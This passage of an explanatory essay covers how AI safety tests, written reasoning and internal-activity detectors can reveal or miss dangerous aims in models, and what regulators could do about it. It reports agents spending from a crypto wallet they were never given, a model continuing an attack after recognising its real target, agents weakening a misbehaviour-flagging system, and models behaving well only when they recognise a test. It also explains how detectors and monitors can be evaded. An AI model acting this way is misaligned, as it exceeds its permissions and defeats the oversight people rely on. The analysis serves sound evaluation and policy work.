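| If the model has a dangerous aim | Chance that it passes | Chance of a dangerous aim after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| It never recognises a test | 30 per cent | 3.2 per cent |
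| It recognises half the tests and behaves well in those | 65 per cent | 6.7 per cent |
| It recognises 95 per cent of them | 96.5 per cent | 9.7 per cent |
| It recognises every test | 100 per cent | 10 per cent |

In the last row, the developer learns nothing from the tests, however many it runs. The same caution applies to GPT-6 Astra's clean record in OpenAI's hacking exercise. Astra may well be safer than its predecessor, but how strongly the record supports that depends on how likely an unsafe Astra would have been to fail.

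A failed test remains informative, because a safe model would rarely fail. Developers should therefore keep testing, but a regulator should give less credit for passes as models get better at recognising tests.

Written reasoning has partly made up for this weakness. In one case on OpenAI's disclosure page, an agent paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that testers had not given it. Forlini reports that the agent considered in its reasoning whether it had permission, then treated the money as "effectively abandoned". Anthropic used such reasoning to compare its three models. Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, Mythos 5 reasoned its way back to believing that it was in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped. Anthropic warns against reading too much into three cases, but it could hardly have made the comparison without the written reasoning.

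This evidence may be getting weaker. OpenAI has said that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. If that continues, investigators will still see what a model did but will know less about why, and the reason often determines whether a small failure points to a larger one. In October OpenAI also disclosed that agents had weakened an internal system for flagging misbehaviour, and said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*).

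### Looking inside the model

Measuring a canister's metal can reveal a pit long before it causes a leak. Researchers hope to detect problems in AI similarly early by examining a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it works, as well as what it writes and does. If a safe and an unsafe model behave identically but differ internally, measuring their internal activity could tell them apart.

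In its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic described patterns of internal activity associated with recognising a test. When it suppressed these patterns, the model in some cases misbehaved noticeably more often, though generally no more than earlier Claude models had. This is evidence that the model's good behaviour in tests partly depended on recognising them. Testers can reduce this effect by suppressing the patterns, provided that they have found all the relevant ones.

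The Hugging Face case shows why detectors of internal activity, like those OpenAI uses for monitoring, are a valuable second source of evidence. Agents could falsify parts of their written records, but falsifying measurements of their own computation would be much harder if they could not reach the measuring system.

Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of models with a dangerous aim and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones. A developer uses it on the model in the third row of the table, which still has a 9.7 per cent chance of a dangerous aim after passing its tests. If the detector does not flag the model, the chance falls to about 1.1 per cent. If it does, the chance rises to about 66 per cent. The detector changes the estimate far more than the behavioural tests did, which is a good reason for a regulator to want such detectors.

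The 90 per cent detection rate is hard to verify. Nobody has a collection of models that developed dangerous aims naturally and hid them, so researchers have to train models with known bad aims and check whether the detector finds them. A planted aim may look different inside the model from one that arose by accident, just as a hot sample may corrode differently from a canister in cool clay. If the detector catches only 20 per cent of the natural cases and finds nothing, the chance falls only from 9.7 to about 8.3 per cent, and the developer could not tell from that result whether the detection rate was 20 or 90 per cent.

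A developer can also ruin a detector by training the model until the detector no longer flags it. The training might remove the dangerous aim, or it might only change the internal activity that the detector responds to. A regulator could reduce this risk by having an outside assessor keep at least one detector that the developer never uses in training, much as an authority could hold sealed forecasts for a carbon dioxide store. The assessor would have to limit how often the developer could test against it, because a developer that tried enough versions of a model would eventually find one that passed by chance.
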